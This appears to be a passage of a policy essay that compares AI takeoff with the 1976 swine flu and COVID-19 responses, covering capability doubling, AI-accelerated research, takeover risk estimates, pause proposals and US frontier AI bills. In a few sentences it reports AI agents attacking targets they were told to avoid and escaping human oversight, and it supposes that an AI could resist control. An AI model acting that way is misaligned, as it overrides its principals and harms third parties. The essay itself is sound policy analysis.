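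Governments also eased restrictions too soon. England lifted most of its restrictions on July 4, 2020, despite advice that this was high-risk. American schools closed at about the same time as schools elsewhere, but whether they stayed closed depended more on local politics than on the number of infections.

### Why the measures were hard to end

President Ford could stop the swine flu program in a day because there was no swine flu to prevent. Ending a COVID-19 measure was harder because the virus was still spreading. If cases rose after a school reopened, parents could blame whoever had reopened it, but the harm to students from keeping it closed would take years to measure, and nobody could trace it to one decision. Officials also could not tell from falling infections whether a measure was working or was no longer needed.

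Herby and colleagues offer a more political explanation, the economist Robert Higgs's "ratchet effect", in which an emergency permanently enlarges the government agencies that respond to it. At least 99 governments declared a state of emergency during the pandemic. But the restrictions themselves ended, sometimes slowly. The UK lifted its last ones in May 2022, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*.

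Britain's measures had review dates from the start. The first lockdown rules for England required ministers to review them every 21 days and expired after six months. The Coronavirus Act, which gave the government many of its other emergency powers, had a two-year limit and allowed the House of Commons to vote on it every six months. But the government had no plan for what to do at each review. In April 2020 ministers announced five tests for easing the lockdown, including a sustained fall in deaths and confidence that a second peak would not overwhelm hospitals. None of the tests set a numerical threshold, so ministers had a lot of discretion in deciding whether they had been met.

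England's plan of February 2021 was more useful. It set out four steps for reopening, at least five weeks apart. This allowed four weeks for the effects of each step to appear in the data and one week's notice of the next. Before each step, ministers had to consider vaccinations, hospital admissions and new variants. When the Delta variant spread, they postponed the last step from June 21 to July 19 so that more people could be vaccinated. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry credits all four UK governments with learning from the earlier lockdowns by then.

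A review date by itself may achieve little. The American public health emergency lasted more than three years, although by law it expired every 90 days unless the health secretary renewed it. It mainly gave agencies money and flexibility, so renewing it burdened the public less than extending a lockdown would have. The Inquiry now recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use.

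Such reviews would be more rigorous if officials also kept the list of assumptions that Neustadt and Fineberg recommended. Many officials closed schools in March 2020 partly because they assumed that children, who spread influenza very effectively, would do the same with COVID-19. A school board that had written down this assumption would have had a specific reason to reconsider in May, when Europe's education ministers compared their experiences.

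## Is AI takeoff like an epidemic?

People who compare AI to a pandemic usually have COVID-19 in mind, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Some remember officials dismissing the virus in February 2020 and fear that governments will dismiss AI too, while others remember the lockdowns and fear another panic.

### COVID-19 as a rehearsal for slow takeoff

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that the pandemic had tested how well the world would handle a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff seems safer than a fast one because people have time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Governments had these advantages with COVID-19 but wasted them. They failed to apply the lessons of the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related disease. Many countries did not stock up on protective equipment and tests in February, and in March some articles still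 called the virus no worse than flu. Krakovna concluded that without more competent institutions, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about AI safety research, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months. That was too slow for COVID-19, but he expected a slow takeoff to leave several years for the important decisions. He doubted, though, that AI would produce an obvious crisis that made governments hurry. He expected AI to bring fewer new problems than the pandemic had. Another commenter answered that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and Shah conceded the point.

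Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to, because the virus appeared suddenly and changed the whole world within months. In a slow takeoff, AI systems everywhere would improve gradually. If he is right, the failures of early 2020 are weaker evidence about how governments would handle a slower change. Krakovna later wrote that she still generally endorsed the analogy and had found more examples of all three failures. But the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only a little, because the response had only mildly surprised her.

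### "This seems overblown"

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026 with *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. He wrote that AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His main evidence was his own job, in which he would describe software to an AI in plain English, leave for four hours and come back to find it finished.

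Shumer was writing about work, not about losing control of AI, and his advice was for individuals. He told readers to spend an hour a day experimenting with the best models, build up savings and be careful about new debt. Readers would lose little by following most of this advice, even if he turned out to be wrong.

John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology show TBPN, objected in *AI Is Not Covid* that infections follow a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and levels off as the virus runs out of people to infect. He saw no such limit close by for AI, but he expected bottlenecks to break up its effects on society into a series of S-shaped curves, with time to adjust between them. He also pointed out that anyone could catch COVID-19, whereas AI will transform some jobs and barely touch others, such as surgery, because patients will still want a human surgeon to operate.

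The second objection is a good reason not to give everyone the same advice. The first is less reassuring, because infections would have leveled off in 2020 too, but only long after hospitals had filled. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also explains that it's very hard to predict a plateau from early data, because small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of where growth will stop.

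Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work with the Abundance Institute, rejected the pandemic comparison in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026). They argued that the comparison frightens people and pushes legislators to restrict a technology that gives ordinary people new abilities. They added that the behavior Shumer seemed to recommend had been poorly calibrated even for a real pandemic.

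### Warnings of another panic

In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for regulation, some writers used COVID-19 as a warning against it. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with any threat from AI. He thought industry self-regulation and comprehensive new rules both mistakenly treat AI as a single technology, rather than a tool with different uses in defense, commerce and medicine. His approach works well for harms that come from a particular use, such as a faulty medical device, but less well for an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside AI companies before anyone applied the new systems to medicine or commerce.

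Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, sees the alarm about AI as another push for controls that benefit elites. But Y2K is a questionable example of a false alarm, because programmers spent years fixing the date bug before 2000, and people still argue about how much trouble this prevented.

Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues more carefully that when a state acts to prevent a catastrophe, officials can relabel failures as necessities and use hypothetical harms to justify new powers. It adds that COVID-19 gives little reason to trust regulators to resist doing this. Krakovna also started from governments' poor performance in the pandemic, but she worried that they would act too late. Both fears can be justified, since the UK government locked down late and then closed schools without properly examining the harm to children.

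In *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026), the pandemic historian Mark Honigsbaum likened warnings about AI to fears about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just described five cases of researchers using the company's model Claude to modify viruses. The virologist Kristian Andersen replied that many of these were basic research with scary-sounding names. Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, accused AI companies of using imaginary bioweapons to distract from the safety of their own products.

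Honigsbaum said he was in no position to judge whether the prophecies of doom were overblown. He noted that turning a design for a virus into a weapon requires an advanced laboratory and willing researchers, but also that a biological disaster remains possible even though none has happened so far. His comparison with gain-of-function research fits AI development better than a comparison with an ordinary epidemic does, because in both fields people deliberately create the hazard, expecting to benefit from it, and could choose not to.

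### What is doubling?

Epidemics are hard to manage mainly because infections keep doubling, and a popular measure of AI capability doubles too. This measure, a model's time horizon, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts their success from the human times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

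COVID-19 cases doubled three times in nine days before social distancing began. At METR's rate, three doublings take almost eleven months, and Britain's lost week in March 2020 corresponds to just over eight months. AI is therefore doubling about 36 times more slowly than the virus, but governments also take much longer to write a law than to close a pub. If a country needed two years to set up a regulator, time horizons would meanwhile grow by a factor of

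2^(24/3.6) = about 100.

That would bring them to 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Doubling makes failing to act in time worse for AI, as it did for COVID-19 in February 2020.

But AI's harm does not grow in proportion to its capability, whereas ten times as many infections cause roughly ten times as many deaths. A model with a 270-hour horizon might do no more harm than one with a 27-hour horizon, or it might be the first model capable of something catastrophic. We can use the delay factor to estimate how soon AI might reach a dangerous level, if we know what that level is, but not to estimate how much damage a month of waiting does.

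It is harder to show that AI capability is doubling than that infections are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale like Celsius, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth has all been above 30 minutes, so the easier progress below that length cannot explain it.

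### How wrong could the time horizons be?

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people took on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Ramez Naam thinks the error is far larger for real work. He used a broader index of AI capability to estimate the time horizons METR's chart would predict for OpenAI's and Google's models, then compared them with the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor tidy tasks with checkable answers. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

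An error in the level only moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon, as long as the doubling time is right.

| Possible overestimate | Factor | Extra time needed at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain human times | 2.3 | 4 months |
| Naam's comparison with OpenAI | 33 | 18 months |
| Naam's comparison with Google | 41 | 19 months |

An error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the starting level, and Naam argues that time horizons for real work are also growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume. Going from 27 hours to 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, would take 19 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months and 38 months if doubling took twice as long. British scientists were uncertain about both the level and the growth rate of COVID-19 in March 2020, and they corrected their estimate of the number of cases before their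 estimate of the doubling time.

Some OpenAI figures show rapid growth in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding, because he looked at tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and reliability may be improving more slowly. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished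 models.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would require a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A simple version of her calculation assumes that better algorithms and more computing power used to contribute equally to progress. If the total doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms has to triple:

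(2 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 3.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling output without more computing power takes 9 times as much labor (3²). Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

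The answer depends heavily on the overall speedup. Mowshowitz gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times, which under the same assumptions implies 2.6 to 25 times as much labor. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that risks were low. In a review that May, METR (2026) criticized the survey's sample size and framing and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

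Epidemics lack this feedback, because a virus doesn't become more contagious when more people have it. If each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, and people disagree about what would stop it and when. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

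OpenAI is more cautious about the overall pace. It announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But its *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

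Even with these doubts, the acceleration of AI research is more like the spread of COVID-19 in February 2020 than the 1976 swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix. At least two leading companies report the acceleration, and neither expects it to stop soon. This makes acting too late more harmful, because the doubling time may shrink while governments are deciding what to do.

### A threat without a base rate

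Flu pandemics arise about three times a century, so an official in 1976 could at least start from a 3% chance of one each year. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI takeoff, because it has never happened. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a substitute by calling alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as the 1960s predictions of mass famine. Other critics start from a zero probability of extinction because humanity has never gone extinct.

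Both arguments rely on biased samples. People usually call a warning a panic only after it fails, so a list of past panics contains few disasters. No species can look back on its own extinction. One of CSIS's examples also supports the opposite conclusion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and CSIS replies that COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths, while the WHO estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than anyone who expected no pandemic.

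Honigsbaum reports that expert estimates of the chance that AI exterminates humanity range from 1% to 50%, a factor of fifty. The advisory committee's private estimates in 1976 differed by a factor of ten. AI resembles the Fort Dix outbreak in lacking a known base rate, since nobody in 1976 knew how many similar outbreaks had died out unnoticed. Not having a base rate can make acting too early or too late more likely. Officials in 1976 relied on the memory of 1918 instead, which encouraged a false alarm, but an official who assumes the probability is zero will miss any new threat.

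### Evidence that companies keep private

Britain learned of the spread of COVID-19 weeks late, and outsiders also learn of AI progress late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, cannot test every important release, and publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. A company's newest internal models may therefore be well ahead of those METR has published results for.

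The measurements also become less precise when they matter most. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's old test had too few long tasks to narrow that range. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

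In February 2020 British doctors mainly tested travelers and so missed infections elsewhere. AI tests have tended to err the other way, overstating AI's abilities by concentrating on the kinds of work it does best. METR has started to correct this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

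AI companies have much of the missing data but don't publish it, whereas in 2020 nobody had it. METR reports that Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. Naam called the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The lack of public data mainly makes people more likely to act too late, because the public could learn of a rapid acceleration months after it began. In this respect, AI is more like COVID-19 in February 2020 than swine flu in 1976, when investigators at Fort Dix could test the recruits and check for cases in nearby towns.

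### No vaccine, but people build the threat

In 1976 the government had a vaccine that manufacturers knew how to make, and economists could estimate what it would cost and what it would prevent. AI has no comparable remedy. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. By superintelligence he means AI that does almost everything better than people. A pause in development could provide more time, as distancing did in 2020, but the benefit would depend on how people used that time.

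Without a tested remedy, a government can accept all the downsides of acting and still prevent nothing, even if the threat is real. This makes false alarms harder to justify. In this respect, AI is more like COVID-19 in February 2020 than swine flu in 1976, though in 2020 scientists at least had long experience of developing vaccines.

Shah thought AI was easier to deal with in one important way than a virus, which spreads unless people stop it. Advanced AI exists only if people build it, so they can prevent the problem instead of just limiting the damage. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Still, if AI's future is the work of a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies, as Shumer describes it, those researchers are much easier to find than a virus in a country of 67 million people.

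OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they can, stopping all AI research would also delay a solution to alignment. OpenAI adds that this doesn't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid AI self-improvement, and that doing so should depend on keeping humans in control and on informed democratic choices.

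### A threat that can respond

The swine flu virus did not change its behavior when Ford announced the vaccination program, but AI companies can respond to restrictions by lobbying, hiding their progress or moving elsewhere. A commenter on Krakovna's post expected several companies to reach similar technology at about the same time, some as cautious as New Zealand was with COVID-19 and others unable to slow down. Unlike New Zealand, which could protect itself by closing its borders, a cautious AI company cannot protect anyone from a system that a competitor builds.

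AI systems might resist too. Wei Dai, another commenter, feared that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. That is speculative, but AI agents have already acted against their instructions. Honigsbaum mentions that OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets they had been told to leave alone.

Neither case is a good guide to the effects of resistance. The possibility of resistance makes acting too late worse, because a measure that works on today's systems might fail on more capable ones. But it can also make a hasty response backfire, for example if a rule slows only the most careful companies.

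### Benefits lost by stopping

Nobody benefits from having influenza, so the only harm in fighting a virus comes from the measures. Slowing AI also delays its benefits, which makes a false alarm more harmful than it was in either pandemic. A limit on training more powerful models would delay the unknown benefits of future models, but it would not take away the tools people already have. Chilson and Frazier, for example, describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening condition and find experts who could help. Dartmouth Health uses AI to find the most urgent of its patients' messages, and researchers at Cambridge have made a device that helps stroke survivors speak.

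Those benefits could be very large. Suppose that more powerful AI would save a million lives a year and that a pause would delay it by one year. The pause would cost a million lives. If AI might also kill all 8 billion people, the pause would save lives on average as long as it reduced that risk by more than

1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

The apparently overwhelming case for a pause resembles the reasoning behind Stallones's four-cell table. He ignored the drawbacks of acting, while this calculation makes the possible harm so large that almost no drawback matters. It would seem to justify nearly any measure that someone claimed might help. It is hard to show that a particular pause would reduce the risk by even 1 in 8,000, and would not increase it by giving more reckless developers the lead.

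### Recovering from a miss

Thousands of people died because Britain locked down late, but the country could still bring infections down, and it planned its 2021 reopening much better. Mowshowitz fears that a mistake with AI could leave no second chance. He defines the "point of no return" as the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass it in 2027. He reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

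If such a point exists, failing to act in time on AI would be far worse than failing to act in time on a pandemic, and this is the best argument for acting on weak evidence. People could still respond after many other AI failures, such as a large cyberattack or a sudden loss of jobs. Shah hopes that developers will learn from the failures of weaker systems and prevent worse ones.

Governments have a mixed record of learning from smaller disasters. Krakovna was right that many countries had learned little from SARS. But South Korea, which had a MERS outbreak in 2015, used the powers it gained afterwards to trace COVID-19 cases. Countries may learn more from their own disasters than from other countries', and no country has yet experienced even a small AI takeoff.

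### Fort Dix or February 2020?

In March 1976 David Mathews combined two uncertainties, whether swine flu would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. People who compare AI to an epidemic can easily do the same. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research resembles the growing outbreaks of February 2020. The evidence that this will end in catastrophe is more like the evidence from Fort Dix, because there have been some alarming incidents but no disaster so far. In March 2020 Marc Lipsitch could address both uncertainties by pointing to the number of severe cases in Italy and Wuhan, but nobody can point to equivalent evidence for AI.

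AI's acceleration might also stay confined to certain kinds of work, just as the virus at Fort Dix spread in crowded barracks but not among civilians. AI has improved fastest in programming and mathematics, which are especially suitable for training because a computer can check the answers. It's harder to train a model to choose a research direction, because people may not know for months whether the choice was good. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

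METR's judgment tasks could therefore play the part that a second outbreak would have played in 1976. Suppose someone gives a rapid takeoff in the next few years a 30% chance. They think a clear improvement on judgment tasks within a year is 80% likely if a takeoff is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. If the improvement appears, the chance of a takeoff rises to

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 41%.

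If it does not appear, the chance falls to 15%. Mowshowitz thinks some people are already overreacting to METR's study of Anthropic. He considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

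## How could AI policy avoid both errors?

Nobody knows whether AI takeoff will begin next year, in twenty years or never, so a good policy has to be worth having in more than one of these cases. The mistakes of 1976 and 2020 suggest five questions to ask about any proposal.

| Question | What went wrong in 1976 | What went wrong in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lead time? | Vaccination started three months late because it needed a liability law that nobody had planned | Britain had too few tests and no plan for a lockdown when it needed both |
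| Can people undo it? | Clinics could not take back an injection | Schools could reopen but could not give back the lost teaching |
| Is preparation separate from use? | Officials decided on manufacturing and mass injection together | Ministers let February pass without preparing |
| What evidence would start, change or end it? | Nobody answered Alexander's question | Britain's tests for easing its lockdown had no numerical thresholds |
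| Who reviews it? | The officials who ran the program also reviewed it | Ministers had to review the lockdown every 21 days, but had no plan for what to do each time |

A proposal can do badly on some of these questions and still be a good idea. The answers mainly show how much evidence it needs. Policymakers should be confident before adopting a measure that is hard to undo. Such measures are hardest to get right when they are also slow to start, because policymakers then have to decide early.

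*Reflections* describes a simple way to estimate lead time, which some schools of public service taught in the 1970s. You start with the last thing you intend to do and work backward through everything that has to happen first. In 1976 the last step was an injection, which required bottled vaccine, which required manufacturers willing to bottle it. Neustadt and Fineberg doubt that anyone could have foreseen the insurers' refusal to cover the program. But they think that if Mathews had questioned the casual assurances that contracts would be enough, he would have discovered that he might need a law.

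The same exercise works for AI. Suppose the last step is a government ordering a company to stop training a model. The government first needs the legal power to give the order, inspectors who know what the company is doing, a standard for what is too dangerous, and a way to check that the company has obeyed. Whichever of these takes longest to set up determines the lead time.

### The bills before Congress

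By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
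| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, strict liability rules and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with an intelligence explosion. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, make a company set and follow limits on the growth of its models' capabilities. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill separates preparation from use, because Congress would create these powers now and CAISI would decide later whether to use them.

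Its weakness is lead time. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, the delay factor is

2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32.

The longest published time horizon, 27 hours, would grow to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. Rules that Congress wrote for models that can do a few days' work would first apply to models that can do a few months' work.

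Nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would let an AI system escape human control, so this calculation does not show that AI would be 32 times as dangerous by then, or dangerous at all. The trend may not continue either. The horizon would reach only about 150 hours if it doubled every 7.2 months, but about 1,700 hours if it doubled every 3 months. The calculation is also not a reason to reject the bill, since starting again on a better one would take even longer.

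Congress would also have to pass the bill first. Representative Jay Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), announced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, praised its sponsors for going from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By early December, the FRONTIER Act had a new version and no formal Republican backer. More than four months had passed since its introduction, longer than METR's time horizons take to double.

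Sponsors drafted the SAFE AI Act even faster. They published an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and had a discussion draft about two weeks later. Legislators can evidently write AI bills in weeks, but most of the lead time comes from passing them and then building the institutions they require.

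The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI work, long before most of the new evaluators and standards were in place. For up to 18 months, the government could stop a company but might not know when to do so. Officials with a vaccine stockpile in 1976 would have had the same problem if nobody had been looking for the virus.

Orders to halt work on an AI model are fairly easy to reverse, because the company can keep the model and resume work later. Congress could have each order expire after a few weeks unless independent evaluators supported renewing it, so that officials could act on weak evidence without a false alarm leading to a permanent ban.

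All three bills also depend on having enough people who can judge an advanced model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which comments on an earlier proposal for reviewing models, warned that such a review is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. It also noted that a private industry of assessors would have to start from scratch, and suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading AI companies. This favors the SAFE AI Act over the other two bills on lead time. The government could also begin hiring and training evaluators before any of the bills passed, and most of that work would be useful even if takeoff never came.

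### Evaluators who already work inside AI companies

Some AI companies have arranged outside evaluation without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, each with an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded".

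These arrangements do well on most of the five questions. They have already started, they are easy to change, and they prepare for a threat without restricting anyone's research. They also address one of the worst problems of February 2020, when governments could not tell how far the virus had spread. If AI progress slows down, the companies will have lost little beyond some staff time and perhaps a few secrets.

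Their main limitation is that METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change. An official who wanted to act on METR's report about Anthropic would have had to decide what the uncertain, heavily redacted findings meant and how to respond, with no agreed answer to either question.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups made a similar complaint in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. They argued that the summer's incidents, in which groups of AI agents escaped human oversight, showed that models need more examination before companies use or release them.

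The White House is moving faster than Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. That gives the companies about four weeks, compared with 18 months for most of the SAFE AI Act. But an executive deadline is easier for a president to withdraw than a law, and auditors who depend on a company's fees may hesitate to criticize it.

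Deciding in advance what happens after certain findings could make these reports more useful. For example, if evaluators estimated that AI had tripled a company's pace of progress, the company might have to tell CAISI within a week, and CAISI might have a month to decide whether to limit further automation. The exact numbers matter less than agreeing on them before anyone knows which company they will affect first.

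### Christiano's case for a pause

Paul Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Christiano, who used to run the US AI Safety Institute, recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he says he is speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano also sees about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. He acknowledges that his support for a pause is uncommon.

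His argument depends on what would happen if companies tried to slow down later. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he says that powerful models, or the techniques for building them, would probably leak or be stolen. A company that noticed a dangerous model might then be afraid to stop, because a rival could take its work and get ahead. Constantin writes that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to copy most of their algorithmic work.

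His proposal could start quickly because it needs no new law. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but that is a big condition, and the two companies would also have to worry about Google and Chinese developers. A pause would be easier to reverse than waiting, since researchers could return to their old projects, while an algorithm stolen in the meantime could not be taken back.

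Christiano expects the security work to take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. Companies could try to do it without pausing, but at the growth rate METR estimates, time horizons would increase by a factor of 3 to 10 before the work was finished, and the companies would have much more capable models to protect from theft.

A pause for security could also have a clear end. Patel mentioned researchers who had used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code, and a company could invite people like them to try again. If several capable teams failed, that would be some evidence that resuming was safe. A foreign intelligence service might still succeed, but this test is much more specific than asking whether officials feel confident.

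Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a much larger commitment, a pause that would last until both security and alignment were ready. According to Patel, Christiano believes that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Researchers don't agree on how to test whether alignment is ready, so such a pause could last for years, or end when people lose patience.

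Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have proposed a step that requires less commitment. In an open letter described in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments could build these tools without using them, so the proposal is similar to the stockpile option. As with a stockpile, governments would need a rule for when to use the tools.

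Lifland and colleagues go further and tentatively propose ways to limit the pace of AI development within the United States alone. They think this would slow Chinese companies too, because those companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. They say they spent less than a week developing the proposals and want to test them through discussion before firmly endorsing them.

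The promotional quotation for Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) gives a reasonable argument for saving a pause for later: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." If the public will tolerate only a short pause, companies might want to use it when their models are powerful enough to help with safety research. Chris Whitty made a similar argument about lockdowns in March 2020, and waiting let the epidemic grow. Christiano replies that waiting could make an AI pause impossible.

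### Which error would cost more?

Katja Grace (2026) writes in *Live disagreements with people around me* that she thinks the choice between overregulating and underregulating AI is easy. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" by comparison, and thinks bad rules would very often do nothing worse than slow AI down by accident. She also doubts that a pause would last forever, and compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who won't let you put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

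Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a country can give up much of a useful technology for decades without ever deciding to. The Option Space, a newsletter that examined how governments responded to past disasters, describes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but utilities canceled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. High costs were probably part of the reason, and existing reactors kept running.

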